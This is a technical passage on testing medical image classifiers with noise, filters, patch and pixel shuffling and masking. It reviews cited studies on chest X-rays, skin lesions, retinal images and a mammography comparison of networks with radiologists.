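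However, training on noise with the same frequency spectrum as an image fault does not always protect against that fault. Yin and colleagues made "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Training on it reduced accuracy under the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have so much of their power at low frequencies.

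The trade-off also depends on how the noise is added. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added noise to one random square of each training image and left the rest clean, so the network could still learn from fine detail. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images was 96.6%, compared with 96.2% for the baseline and 94.1% for noise over the whole image. The average error on faults other than noise fell by 14%, while ordinary noise training left it almost unchanged. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) alternates clean and noisy data during training and reports gains on clean images, damaged images and images from other sources.

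#### Medical evidence

Several faults in medical images resemble fog or lost contrast. Scattered X-rays add haze, incorrect exposure shifts the brightness, and an uneven magnetic field shades one side of an MRI scan. If the trade-off also holds for medical images, training with noise could make a classifier more vulnerable to all of these faults. Direct tests of this on medical images are hard to find.

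In *Noise Injection*, Mai and Hall (2025) trained a network to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on 509 chest X-rays from Spain. They added Gaussian, speckle, Poisson or impulse noise during training and averaged the results over 31 runs. With noise, the AUC rose from 0.827 to 0.879 on X-rays from the United States and Germany but fell from 0.886 to 0.858 on unseen Spanish X-rays. Specificity, the share of negative cases called correctly, changed little on the outside images but fell from 0.778 to 0.725 on the Spanish ones.

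The improvement is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. The outside COVID-19 images all came from different collections than the outside pneumonia images, so a network could still gain from recognising the source, as in the case DeGrave and colleagues examined. Mai and Hall also kept the feature-extracting layers fixed and trained only the final part, which limits how much noise could change what the network detects. They did not test haze, exposure or contrast separately.

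Di Salvo and colleagues tested classifiers on categories of fault held out of training. Training on a mixture of other faults raised the average AUC on every dataset, by between 0.4 and 8.5 points. This agrees with the AutoAugment result that variety helps, but it is only indirect evidence about noise because the mixture doesn't isolate its effect. A direct test would train one classifier normally and another with Gaussian noise as the only added fault, then compare them on scatter, exposure and uneven shading.

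The trade-off also affects how to interpret a noise test. A classifier may withstand strong noise only because it was trained with such noise, so anyone judging the result should ask which augmentations the developer used.

### Do simulated faults predict performance at a new hospital?

Critics object that robustness to simulated faults need not carry over to real ones. The evidence from photographs is mixed. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) cites work in which robustness to simulated blur predicted robustness to real blur well, and other work in which robustness to the usual simulated faults did not correlate with robustness to natural changes. Its own experiments found that some selections of faults predict robustness to natural changes much better than others. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*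 (2025) found a very strong correlation between average performance on simulated faults and on ACDC, a set of driving scenes in bad conditions.

A correlation of that kind can arise merely because better models do better on everything. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore uses effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on shifted images beyond what its score on ordinary images would predict. A medical comparison needs the same correction. It should compare classifiers with similar AUCs at the original hospital and test whether those that withstand simulated faults also lose less performance at the new one.

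Real faults in medical images sometimes affect classifiers in the same way as simulated ones. Cheng and colleagues tested models on retinal photographs that had real defects but were still readable, and most of the models again lost accuracy. MedGemma's fell by 41%. But image defects are only one of the differences between hospitals. Patients, disease rates, positioning, image processing and the way doctors assign labels can also vary.

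DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 classifier did much worse at new hospitals largely because it had learned differences between two image collections. Adding noise to its test images could have revealed sensitivity to noise, but not this problem. Only data from the new hospital can establish a classifier's overall performance there. Simulation can still help answer narrower questions, such as whether a classifier will still work well after a planned reduction in radiation dose. Even then, the researcher should compare the simulated images with real low-dose ones, checking the strength of the noise, its spectrum and how it varies with brightness.

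## Shuffling patches and pixels, and masking regions

Filters and noise treat every part of an image alike, so they can't show whether a classifier relies on the image's arrangement or on a particular region. Patch shuffling breaks up the arrangement, pixel shuffling leaves only the brightness histogram, and masking hides a chosen region. Shuffling and masking also add artifacts, such as false edges and the outline of the mask, and a classifier may respond to those instead.

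### How to shuffle patches

1. Choose a grid of *g* × *g* squares, and resize or crop the image so that *g* divides its sides exactly.
2. Draw a random order for the squares, with a new draw for every image.
3. Paste the squares back in that order without turning them.
4. Classify the result, repeat with several random orders and average the scores.

Some papers give the number of squares along each side of the grid, and others give the width of each square in pixels. A higher number means more damage to the image in the first case and less in the second. On a 224×224-pixel image, a grid of 4 has sixteen squares, each 56 pixels wide.

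Randomly shuffling the squares of an image leaves one of them in its original place on average, however many squares there are. In a 2×2 grid, that square is a quarter of the image, and one in 24 shuffles reproduces the original exactly. Coarse grids therefore need a rule that every square must move.

The grid also determines whether lesions survive. If a lesion has diameter *d* and the squares have side *s*, the chance that a randomly placed lesion stays in one piece is

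$$\left(1-\frac{d}{s}\right)^2 \qquad (d<s)$$

On a chest X-ray 400 mm wide, an 8 × 8 grid gives 50 mm squares, and a 10 mm nodule stays whole 64% of the time. This falls to 36% with a 16 × 16 grid and 4% with a 32 × 32 grid. Coarse grids therefore mostly test whether the classifier uses the layout of the chest, while fine grids also test whether it can recognise a nodule in pieces. A severity curve mixes the two effects, so the researcher should mark where the squares become as small as the lesions.

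Empty background causes another problem. Mammograms, which Oleszkiewicz and colleagues shuffled, have large black areas, so shuffling every square scatters black ones through the breast. Shuffling only the squares that contain tissue avoids this.

### False edges

Burgert and colleagues measured separately how much the false edges along the seams affect a network. They shuffled a photograph, copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the seams and pasted only those strips onto the intact photograph. In a 224-pixel image, the strips cover about 2% of the pixels for a 2×2 grid, 5% for a 4×4 grid and 12% for an 8×8 grid. The table gives relative accuracy, where 1 is the network's accuracy on intact photographs.

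| Grid | Standard ResNet50, seams only | Standard ResNet50, shuffled | Modern ResNet50, seams only | Modern ResNet50, shuffled | ConvNeXtV2, seams only | ConvNeXtV2, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.950 | 0.921 | 0.983 | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.809 | 0.548 | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.957 | 0.859 |
| 8 | 0.540 | 0.069 | 0.554 | 0.344 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

The modern ResNet50 has the same design as the standard one but had longer, more varied training, and ConvNeXtV2 is a newer CNN. Burgert and colleagues conclude that false edges alone don't explain the harm done by shuffling, and the table supports this. But the edges matter a lot for some networks. At a grid of 4, they lowered the modern ResNet50's accuracy by 0.130, compared with 0.163 for full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2's accuracy hardly changed even at a grid of 8. The overlay slightly overstates the edges' effect because its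 strips also interrupt real contours. Since the effect varies so much between networks, anyone shuffling medical images should run this control on the classifier they are testing.

#### Grids and vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into squares called tokens. If each token is 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel-wide square image has 196 tokens, in 14 rows of 14. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position.

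With a grid of 7, each square is 32 pixels wide and holds exactly four tokens, so every seam runs between tokens. The network receives the same 196 tokens as before, but with different position codes. With a grid of 6, the squares are about 37.3 pixels wide, and four of the five seams in each direction cut through a line of tokens. As a result, 96 of the 196 tokens contain pieces of unrelated squares, and many of the others hold content shifted by a few pixels relative to the original tokens. A transformer may therefore do better with a grid of 7 than with a grid of 6, although the finer grid breaks up the image more.

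For this image and token size, patch edges line up with token edges only at grids of 2, 7 and 14. CNNs have no token edges, and their small filters slide across every seam between patches, so comparing a CNN with a transformer at a grid of 7 favours the transformer. Testing the transformer at both 6 and 7 is more informative. If its AUC holds at 7 but falls at 6, the drop is probably due to broken tokens rather than lost layout.

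#### Shuffling without seams

Some classifiers of tissue slides can be tested with a shuffle that creates no false edges. A whole slide is too large for one network, so a program cuts it into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and combines the lists into a diagnosis. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes a test that keeps those lists fixed and shuffles only the patches' coordinates. The shuffle lowered the AUC of TransMIL, a method built on a transformer, from 0.8450 to 0.8425 on one collection and by less than 0.002 on two others. TransMIL had therefore learned to diagnose the slides almost entirely from the contents of the patches. AB-MIL, another method in the comparison, ignores the order of patches by design, so its unchanged AUC doesn't show what it learned.

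*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of generated images made from the same sixteen squares, arranged to look like a different object in each. A classifier that names both objects correctly must be using the arrangement, since the squares are identical. No comparable medical images seem to exist, and making them would require a realistic way to change an image's diagnosis by rearranging its pieces.

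### What shuffling showed on photographs

Burgert and colleagues checked on 800 ImageNet photographs what a grid of 6 destroys. They used two measures of texture and two of shape, scaled so that an intact photograph scores 1:

| Measure | What it compares | Score after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Local variance | Variation in brightness inside small windows | 1.000 |
| High-frequency energy | Share of the image's energy in fine detail | 1.000 |
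| Edge similarity | Edge maps of the two images | 0.205 |
| Gradient correlation | Direction and strength of brightness changes at each pixel | 0.147 |

The scores suggest that shuffling preserves texture and removes most of the shape, but both kinds of score have limits. Seams between patches add fine detail, but the formulas cap the texture scores at 1, which hides any increase. The shape measures compare pixels at the same position, so sliding an intact object sideways would also give a low score. A low shape score therefore shows that the contours have moved, but not that the object is unrecognisable.

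People can in fact still recognise most of the shuffled photographs. Twenty participants saw images from sixteen categories for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a noise pattern, and chose a category by name. Each person saw only one version of any photograph. For comparison, the group also suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table again gives relative accuracy:

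| Viewer | Shuffled, grid 3 | Shuffled, grid 6 | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 |
| Standard ResNet50 | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 |
| Modern ResNet50 | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 |

The scoring rule accounts for some of the gap between people and networks. A network's answer counted as correct only if its score for the category exceeded 0.5. When the group instead accepted the highest-scoring category, the figure for a grid of 6 rose from 0.276 to 0.361 for the standard ResNet50 and from 0.647 to 0.748 for ConvNeXtV2, which brought ConvNeXtV2 close to the human result.

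#### The case against texture bias

Burgert and colleagues criticise the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues that used pictures combining one object's outline with another's surface. The "texture" included colours and pieces of recognisable contour. It also covered the background, so it took up far more of the picture than the shape did. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

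A network that relied mainly on texture should still classify images well after they are shuffled on a grid of 6, because the texture inside each square is intact. The standard ResNet50 kept only 28% of its accuracy, compared with 80% after texture smoothing. False edges can't account for all of that loss, since they left it with 54% even at the finer grid of 8. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs rely mostly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this reliance.

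The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable because the two kinds of damage were not equally strong. By the group's own measures, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The group also did not run a retraining control on shuffled photographs.

Later work supports the criticism of the original pictures but doesn't settle the argument. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let networks choose from all their categories. The networks identified the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. A preference calculated from so few recognised pictures is hard to interpret. The score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. However, Kim and colleagues object that Burgert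 and colleagues don't fully account for simple texture cues.

#### Reading a drop, and retraining

A large drop in accuracy under shuffling need not be a fault. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, treated it as a sign that a network had learned shape. On photographs shuffled with a grid of 4, a normally trained network was right 67% of the time, and one first trained on edge drawings was right 34% of the time. Yet greater use of shape did not consistently make networks more robust to noise and blur. In a medical test, a drop is welcome if the diagnosis should depend on layout, as it should for an enlarged heart but mostly shouldn't for a cluster of calcium specks.

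The retraining control works for shuffling as it does for filters. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), networks trained and tested on shuffled images identified which image generator had made each one with 99.43% accuracy for 32-pixel squares and 92.49% for 8-pixel squares. Marks of an image's source can therefore survive in very small pieces of it. If scanners leave similar marks, a medical classifier that still works on shuffled images may be recognising the hospital.

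For comparisons between datasets, Burgert and colleagues subtract the chance level before dividing:

$$\text{relative score} = \frac{A_{\text{shuffled}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{intact}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 keeps 78% of the AUC but only half of the performance above chance. By the chance-corrected measure, shuffling generally harmed medical classifiers less than classifiers of photographs.

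### Pixel shuffling as an estimate of shortcuts

A classifier trained on normal images doesn't work on pixel-shuffled ones, so the test always involves retraining. Ong Ly and colleagues draw a new random order for each image on every pass through the training data. The order must vary because if every image had the same one, each pixel would still correspond to a fixed place in the body, and a network could learn from the scrambled layout.

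Their study covers 13 datasets from 207,487 patients. The classifiers trained on shuffled data had an average AUC of 0.73, although no doctor could read anything in those images, recordings or notes. Ong Ly and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in how hospitals acquire data. For example, sicker patients may go through a particular scanner, whose settings change the histogram. Their prediction of the AUC at another hospital subtracts this advantage from the normal classifier's AUC:

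$$P_{\text{estimated}} = P_{\text{source}} - P_{\text{shuffled}} + 0.5$$

The chest X-ray example given earlier came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of about 377,000 images from Boston, and CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. There, 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 gives 0.72, or 0.73 with unrounded figures, which matches the AUC found on CheXpert. The other results were less uniform:

| Training data | Normal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | AUC found elsewhere |
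|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT, scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

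In every pairing of training and test data except the ECG, the estimate was within 0.06 of the AUC measured on outside data. In eight of the eleven pairings, it was closer to that AUC than the original AUC was. That is a good record for a method that needs no outside data, but six of the pairings reuse the same three chest X-ray collections, so their results are not independent. The lung-sound result is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.81 for the AUC on outside data.

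The formula's prediction for the ECG result was off by 0.18. It also predicted too large a drop for the classifier trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, whose AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. Assuming no drop would have been more accurate for that classifier.

The formula can also be too optimistic. A shortcut that depends on structure, such as the position of a letter on an X-ray, may leave the histogram unchanged and escape detection. Shortcuts can also go undetected if the classifier is badly trained on the shuffled images, because its low AUC makes the dataset look clean. Training a simple classifier directly on the histograms is an easy check, since a shuffled grey image contains no information beyond its histogram.

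Pooling data from several hospitals didn't remove the problem. The shuffled AUC was 0.63 for MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.68 after Ong Ly and colleagues added X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. The network may first recognise the source of an image and then apply the shortcut for that source.

### Whether histograms contain signs of disease

The subtraction is only fair if the histogram holds no real sign of disease. The shuffled classifiers did little better than guessing on shuffled data from other sources, but this doesn't prove that the histogram holds no such sign. Different brightness settings between hospitals can hide a real sign, such as the bright pixels that fluid adds.

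The ECG classifiers were an exception, with an AUC of 0.60 on shuffled recordings from elsewhere. One of the two diagnoses was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often makes the electrical waves taller. Shuffling a recording in time preserves the heights of the waves, so some real evidence of hypertrophy probably survived, and subtracting it would make the estimate too low.

Ong Ly and colleagues point out that obesity increases the risk of an enlarged heart and may also change the histogram of a chest X-ray. A classifier that uses this change in the histogram would keep its advantage at most hospitals but lose it in a population without obesity. This case is harder to judge, because whether the classifier is using a shortcut depends on where it will be used.

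Skin images give a clearer counterexample. In *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025) predicted melanoma from the share of the image that the lesion covers, with an AUC of 0.72 and without using a neural network to make the prediction. Lesions are usually darker than the skin around them, so pixel shuffling would preserve much of this information in the proportion of dark pixels. Dermatologists also look for a large diameter as one of the signs of melanoma.

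A researcher can test the normal classifier more directly by giving all test images the same histogram while preserving each image's ranking of pixels by brightness. This leaves the anatomy in place. If the AUC hardly changes, the classifier didn't need the differences between histograms, even if a shuffled classifier could learn from them. If the AUC falls, the change in contrast may be the cause, so a retraining control is necessary.

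### Hiding the relevant region

Masking relies on medical knowledge of where a disease appears in an image. If a classifier still detects a lung disease after the lungs are removed from the X-ray, it may be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They made five versions of each image: the full X-ray, one with the outlined lungs blacked out, one with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, one with only the outlined lungs kept, and one with only the rectangle kept. They trained a separate set of classifiers on each version and tested each set on all five.

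The classifier trained on full X-rays detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) with an AUC of 0.86 when the outlined lungs were missing. With only the outlined lungs visible, its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Restoring the rest of the rectangle raised the AUC to 0.91.

This result may partly reflect signs of disease that remain after the lungs are masked, rather than a classifier that ignores the lungs. The fluid lies between the lung and the chest wall and makes the base of the lung look white. An automatic outline that follows the dark, air-filled part may leave the fluid outside, so the image "without lungs" can still show the disease. The shape of the blacked-out area may also reveal that the lung is smaller than normal.

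Blacking out the whole rectangle is the stronger test because it removes both the fluid and the outline. Classifiers trained and tested on those images still had AUCs of at least 0.74 for all five conditions, and at least 0.85 for effusion. Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident to read a sample of the images. With the lungs hidden by either method, the resident found only 2 of 35 conditions, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left in view. The evidence is limited because only one person read the images, but it supports the view that the classifiers used something that doctors don't.

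The results from another hospital are harder to interpret. Classifiers trained on images without the rectangle had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58 on American X-rays, which could mean that they relied on a shortcut specific to the Spanish data. But Sourget and colleagues tested them on full American X-rays, so the AUCs could also be low because the classifiers had been trained only on masked images. Testing them on American images masked in the same way would have distinguished between these explanations.

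#### When the mask gives the answer away

The group also studied glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the retina. The results on photographs from the Chákṣu collection looked reassuring, because the classifiers seemed to rely on the disc. Classifiers trained and tested with the disc hidden had AUCs of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, compared with 0.68 for full photographs and 0.78 for the disc alone.

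However, the classifier may have used the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Doctors look at the size of the pale cup relative to the disc. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area in only one of the two patient groups, even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC of the classifier trained on discs to 1.0. This shows that the classifier was extremely sensitive to the size of the visible area, although enlarging it also revealed some extra retina.

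Masks of the same size and shape avoid this leak. If these would hide too much, the researcher can give each patient a mask drawn for another patient, or try to predict the diagnosis from the masks alone.

### The dispute over skin lesions

The best-known masking result comes from Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They used two collections of dermoscopy images, which are magnified photographs of skin: 872 from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the public ISIC Archive. They removed the signs of melanoma in steps and retrained the network each time:

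1. They blacked out the lesion but left its silhouette.
2. They covered the silhouette with a black rectangle, which hid the border.
3. They enlarged every smaller rectangle to 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, or about 70% of the area, to hide the size.

Even after the last step, the network did much better than guessing. Bolelli and colleagues give the AUC as 0.712. On completely black images it was 0.50, as expected. The network also beat guessing when Bissoto and colleagues trained it on ISIC images and tested it on the atlas. They concluded that the network was exploiting unintended patterns from the way the images were taken, and noted that dermatologists had scored only 0.67 in a published benchmark. That benchmark used a different set of 100 images, so the comparison is weak, but the network's score above 0.50 still needs an explanation.

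Bolelli and colleagues, at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, argue that the rectangles still revealed the lesion's size. The third step set a minimum size, so larger lesions kept larger rectangles. To show how much this could matter, they used the covered share of the image directly as a melanoma score:

| What determines the score | AUC, ISIC images | AUC, Modena images |
|---|---|---|
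| Area of the lesion | 0.722 | 0.698 |
| Area of the rectangle | 0.715 | 0.692 |
| Area of the rectangle, at least 70% of the image | 0.622 | 0.652 |

The reply shows that Bissoto and colleagues had not removed all information about the lesion. It doesn't fully explain their result, because 0.622 is well below 0.712. The two groups used different selections of ISIC images, so the gap may not be exact, but other cues such as rulers, ink or the surrounding skin could account for some of it.

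The size of a lesion in the image is also an ambiguous sign. Dermoscopy images come at different magnifications, often with no scale, so a lesion that fills the frame isn't necessarily large. Bolelli and colleagues suggest that malignant lesions may be hard to fit into the picture. The link between apparent size and malignancy also held on the Modena images, so it isn't limited to one archive, but it could still fail in a clinic that frames its photographs differently.

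Lesion size adds little when a network can see the full image. Bolelli and colleagues removed size differences by cropping or padding each image until the lesion filled 80% of it, then retrained the networks. One network's AUC rose from 0.967 to 0.972, and another's fell from 0.957 to 0.955. As in any retraining control, a network trained on images with the lesion covered may rely on a cue that a network trained on normal images ignores.

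The same study shows that AUC can make a classifier trained on masked images look better than it is. A network trained only on black-and-white silhouettes had an AUC of 0.80, but at a threshold of 0.5 it detected only 6.6% of melanomas. Lowering the threshold to about 0.06 raised the share detected to 85%. At that threshold, the network correctly identified only 53% of the other lesions as not melanoma.

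Bolelli and colleagues claim only that the earlier experiment failed to prove bias in the ISIC images, not that the images are free of it. A better experiment would cover the same central area in every image, exclude lesions that extend beyond it and retrain the network. An AUC well above 0.5 would then have to come from the visible margin. Testing the network on images from another hospital, covered in the same way, would show whether the signal in the margin is specific to the ISIC archive.

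## A full example: filtered mammograms read by classifiers and radiologists

Two studies by overlapping teams, centred on New York University (NYU), show how a perturbation test can go from a first trial to an interpretation. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues applied all four perturbations to two mammogram classifiers. Makino and colleagues then followed up on the low-pass filter by giving the same filtered mammograms to networks and radiologists. They released a preprint in 2020 and a more cautious final version in 2022.

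### The data and the two classifiers

The NYU Breast Cancer Screening Dataset has 229,426 exams from 141,473 patients. A standard exam has four images, showing each breast from two angles. The cancer labels come from biopsies and record whether each breast had a malignant or a benign finding. Because so few patients have cancer, the team first trained the networks to predict BI-RADS categories (radiologists' ratings of how suspicious an exam looks) and then trained them on the cancer labels.

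Oleszkiewicz and colleagues tested two published designs. The Deep Multi-View classifier (DMV) takes all four images at once, as a radiologist does when comparing the breasts. The Globally-Aware Multiple Instance Classifier (GMIC) takes one image at a time. A small network scans the whole image for suspicious patches, a larger network examines those patches, and GMIC combines the two results.

The team perturbed only the test images. They cut each image into 64 squares for shuffling, and added noise with a standard deviation of 1,600 on the scale of 0 to 4,095, or 39% of the range. Both filters had sharp cut-offs. The paper gives the cut-off as 2.0 mm but the unit as cycles per millimetre. Two cycles per millimetre is a wavelength of 0.5 mm, not 2 mm, so the two readings describe very different filters. According to a figure caption, the low-pass filter gets milder as the number rises, which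 fits a frequency better than a wavelength.

### Reading the AUC table

The number in brackets is the AUC under the perturbation minus the AUC under noise of the same average size. A negative number means that the perturbation lowered the AUC more than the noise did.

| Test images | DMV | GMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| High-pass | 0.54 (−0.15) | 0.59 (−0.13) |
| Low-pass | 0.77 (−0.01) | 0.87 (+0.10) |
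| Noise, standard deviation 1,600 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Patch shuffling | 0.60 (−0.10) | 0.70 (−0.08) |

High-pass filtering and shuffling hurt both classifiers' performance more than the same amount of noise did, so the kind of change mattered as well as its size. However, the high-pass result doesn't prove that the classifiers need broad shading, because the filter also removes brightness and contrast, and the paper doesn't mention restoring them.

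Low-pass filtering lowered AUC by similar amounts, 0.04 for GMIC and 0.06 for DMV. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues conclude that GMIC is significantly more robust than DMV to this filter, but most of GMIC's apparent advantage comes from its greater sensitivity to noise, which makes the filter look mild in comparison. GMIC's AUC was 0.10 higher under the filter than under matched noise. Subtracting the bracketed numbers from the filtered AUCs gives the AUCs under matched noise, 0.77 for GMIC and 0.78 for DMV, so the noise lowered GMIC's AUC by 0.14 and DMV's by 0.05.

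The raw drop and the difference from matched noise measure different things, so a report needs both. The table has no confidence intervals, and differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between classifiers may be due to chance.

### Microcalcifications

Microcalcifications are so small that radiologists often have to zoom in to see them clearly. Many are harmless, but they can be the only visible sign of an early cancer. *Maximum-Likelihood Estimation of Glandular Fraction for Mammography* (2023) reports that mammography finds 30–50% of non-palpable cancers (those too small or deep to feel) through microcalcifications.

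Blurring removes small specks long before it removes larger lesions. For a flat, round spot of radius *a* and a Gaussian low-pass filter with cut-off wavelength *λ*, the share of contrast left at the centre of the spot is

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi^2a^2}{\lambda^2}\right)$$

| Cut-off wavelength | Speck 0.5 mm across | Mass 10 mm across |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 99% | 100% |
| 1 mm | 71% | 100% |
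| 2 mm | 27% | 100% |
| 4 mm | 7% | 100% |

How to interpret GMIC's small loss therefore depends on the ambiguous unit. If the filter cut at 2 mm, most specks would have nearly vanished, and GMIC must have ranked most cancers by other signs. If it cut at 0.5 mm, many specks would have survived, and you would expect a small loss. The sharp-edged filter gives somewhat different percentages, but the two cases still differ in the same way.

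Oleszkiewicz and colleagues showed image patches in which mild filtering made faint microcalcifications disappear and strong filtering made even conspicuous ones fade. These images support their argument that a mammogram classifier should be somewhat sensitive to low-pass filtering.

The argument is sound for a cancer whose only sign is a cluster of microcalcifications. But a cancer that also forms a large mass should remain detectable, so not every drop in AUC is desirable. To check whether the filter had removed useful information, the team also trained GMIC on filtered images. Its performance still fell as the filter became stronger, so fine detail helps to find cancer. But the team pooled all the cancers in this test, so the result doesn't show whether microcalcifications were the detail that mattered.

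### Adding radiologists

Makino and colleagues divided the cancers into microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions. The soft tissue lesions consisted of masses (areas of dense tissue), asymmetries (dense areas in one breast that don't qualify as masses) and architectural distortions (places where the tissue is pulled inward, often with thin lines radiating from them).

Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and classified each breast as malignant or not. For every exam, the software chose one of nine severities at random, from no filter to a Gaussian low-pass filter with a cut-off of 4 mm. No radiologist saw an exam twice, because remembering it could have influenced a second reading. The team also trained five copies of each classifier from different random starts and ran them on every exam at every severity. The main results are for GMIC, but the DMV results led to the same conclusions.

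Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had cancer, 356 had a benign finding and 1,022 had no biopsy. Among those with cancer, 26 had microcalcifications, 21 had masses, 12 had asymmetries and 4 had distortions. The paper gives a total of 30 malignant soft-tissue cases, fewer than the 37 masses, asymmetries and distortions combined, probably because some breasts had more than one of these.

Having each radiologist read each exam only once avoids memory effects but leaves little data. Ten radiologists produced 300 readings of the 30 malignant soft tissue cases, or about 33 at each of the nine severities. The five networks produced 150 predictions per severity for the same cases.

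#### The statistical model

A simple comparison of averages would be unreliable, because at a given severity one radiologist may have seen harder cases than another. Makino and colleagues therefore modelled each prediction as a weighted coin toss, known as a Bernoulli variable:

$$\hat y^{(n)}_{r,s}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma\left(b_g+\mu^{(n)}+\gamma_{s,g}+\nu_{r,g}\right)\right)$$

Here *ŷ* is 1 if reader *r* calls breast *n* malignant at severity *s*, and 0 otherwise. A reader is a radiologist or a network. The logistic function *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*) turns the sum into a probability.

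| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b*_g | How readily readers call cases in group *g* malignant |
| *μ*⁽ⁿ⁾ | How much more or less suspicious breast *n* looks than others in its group |
| *γ*_s,g | The effect of filter severity *s* on group *g* |
| *ν*_r,g | How much more or less readily reader *r* calls cases in group *g* malignant |

If the other three terms add up to 1, the probability of a malignant call is 73% without a filter effect. A *γ* of −1 lowers it to 50%, and a *γ* of −2 to 27%. The other terms account for differences between cases and between readers, so *γ* measures the effect of the filter alone.

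The networks give scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers. The team calibrated these scores, then used each one as the probability of a malignant call.

The study reports two outcomes. Predictive confidence is the estimate of *γ*, where a negative value means fewer malignant calls. Class separability is how well the predictions distinguish cancers from other cases. It is measured with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the predictions for the two groups. If 70% of cancers and 20% of other cases score above some threshold, and no other threshold gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.5, which is also the highest value of Youden's index at any threshold.

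Each term in the model has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so the estimate of *γ* stays closer to zero when there are few readings. Malignant and benign lesions of the same type share one *γ*, so if blurring made cancers look less suspicious and benign lesions more suspicious, the two effects could cancel out.

### Results by type of lesion

| Reader | Microcalcifications | Soft tissue lesions |
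|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Confidence and separability fall | Almost no effect |
| Networks trained on normal images | Confidence and separability fall | Confidence and separability fall |
| Networks trained on filtered images | Both still fall, especially under strong filters | Confidence falls less, and separability holds |

The radiologists' results fit the physics of blurring. Even the strongest filter leaves the centre of a 10 mm mass at full contrast, while a 0.5 mm speck keeps only 7% of its contrast. The networks' trouble with soft tissue is harder to explain, since large lesions remain in the image.

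In the retraining control, training on filtered images restored the networks' ability to separate cancers from other cases for soft tissue lesions, so most of the original loss came from distribution shift. For microcalcifications, most of the loss remained, so the filter had removed information that the networks needed.

The radiologists and networks also responded differently to the loss of microcalcifications. The radiologists' separability declined steadily under the milder filters and then levelled off, whereas the networks' held under the milder filters and declined under the stronger ones. In their preprint, Makino and colleagues took this as evidence that networks and radiologists use different fine detail. In the final version, they call the comparison inconclusive, which is the safer reading because there were at most 26 malignant cases.

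The claim about soft tissue lesions changed in a similar way. The preprint described the fine detail the networks used as spurious because radiologists did well without it. That doesn't follow, since a lesion can have two real signs and a reader may need only one. The final version concludes that networks and radiologists use different features for these lesions, and no longer calls the networks' features spurious.

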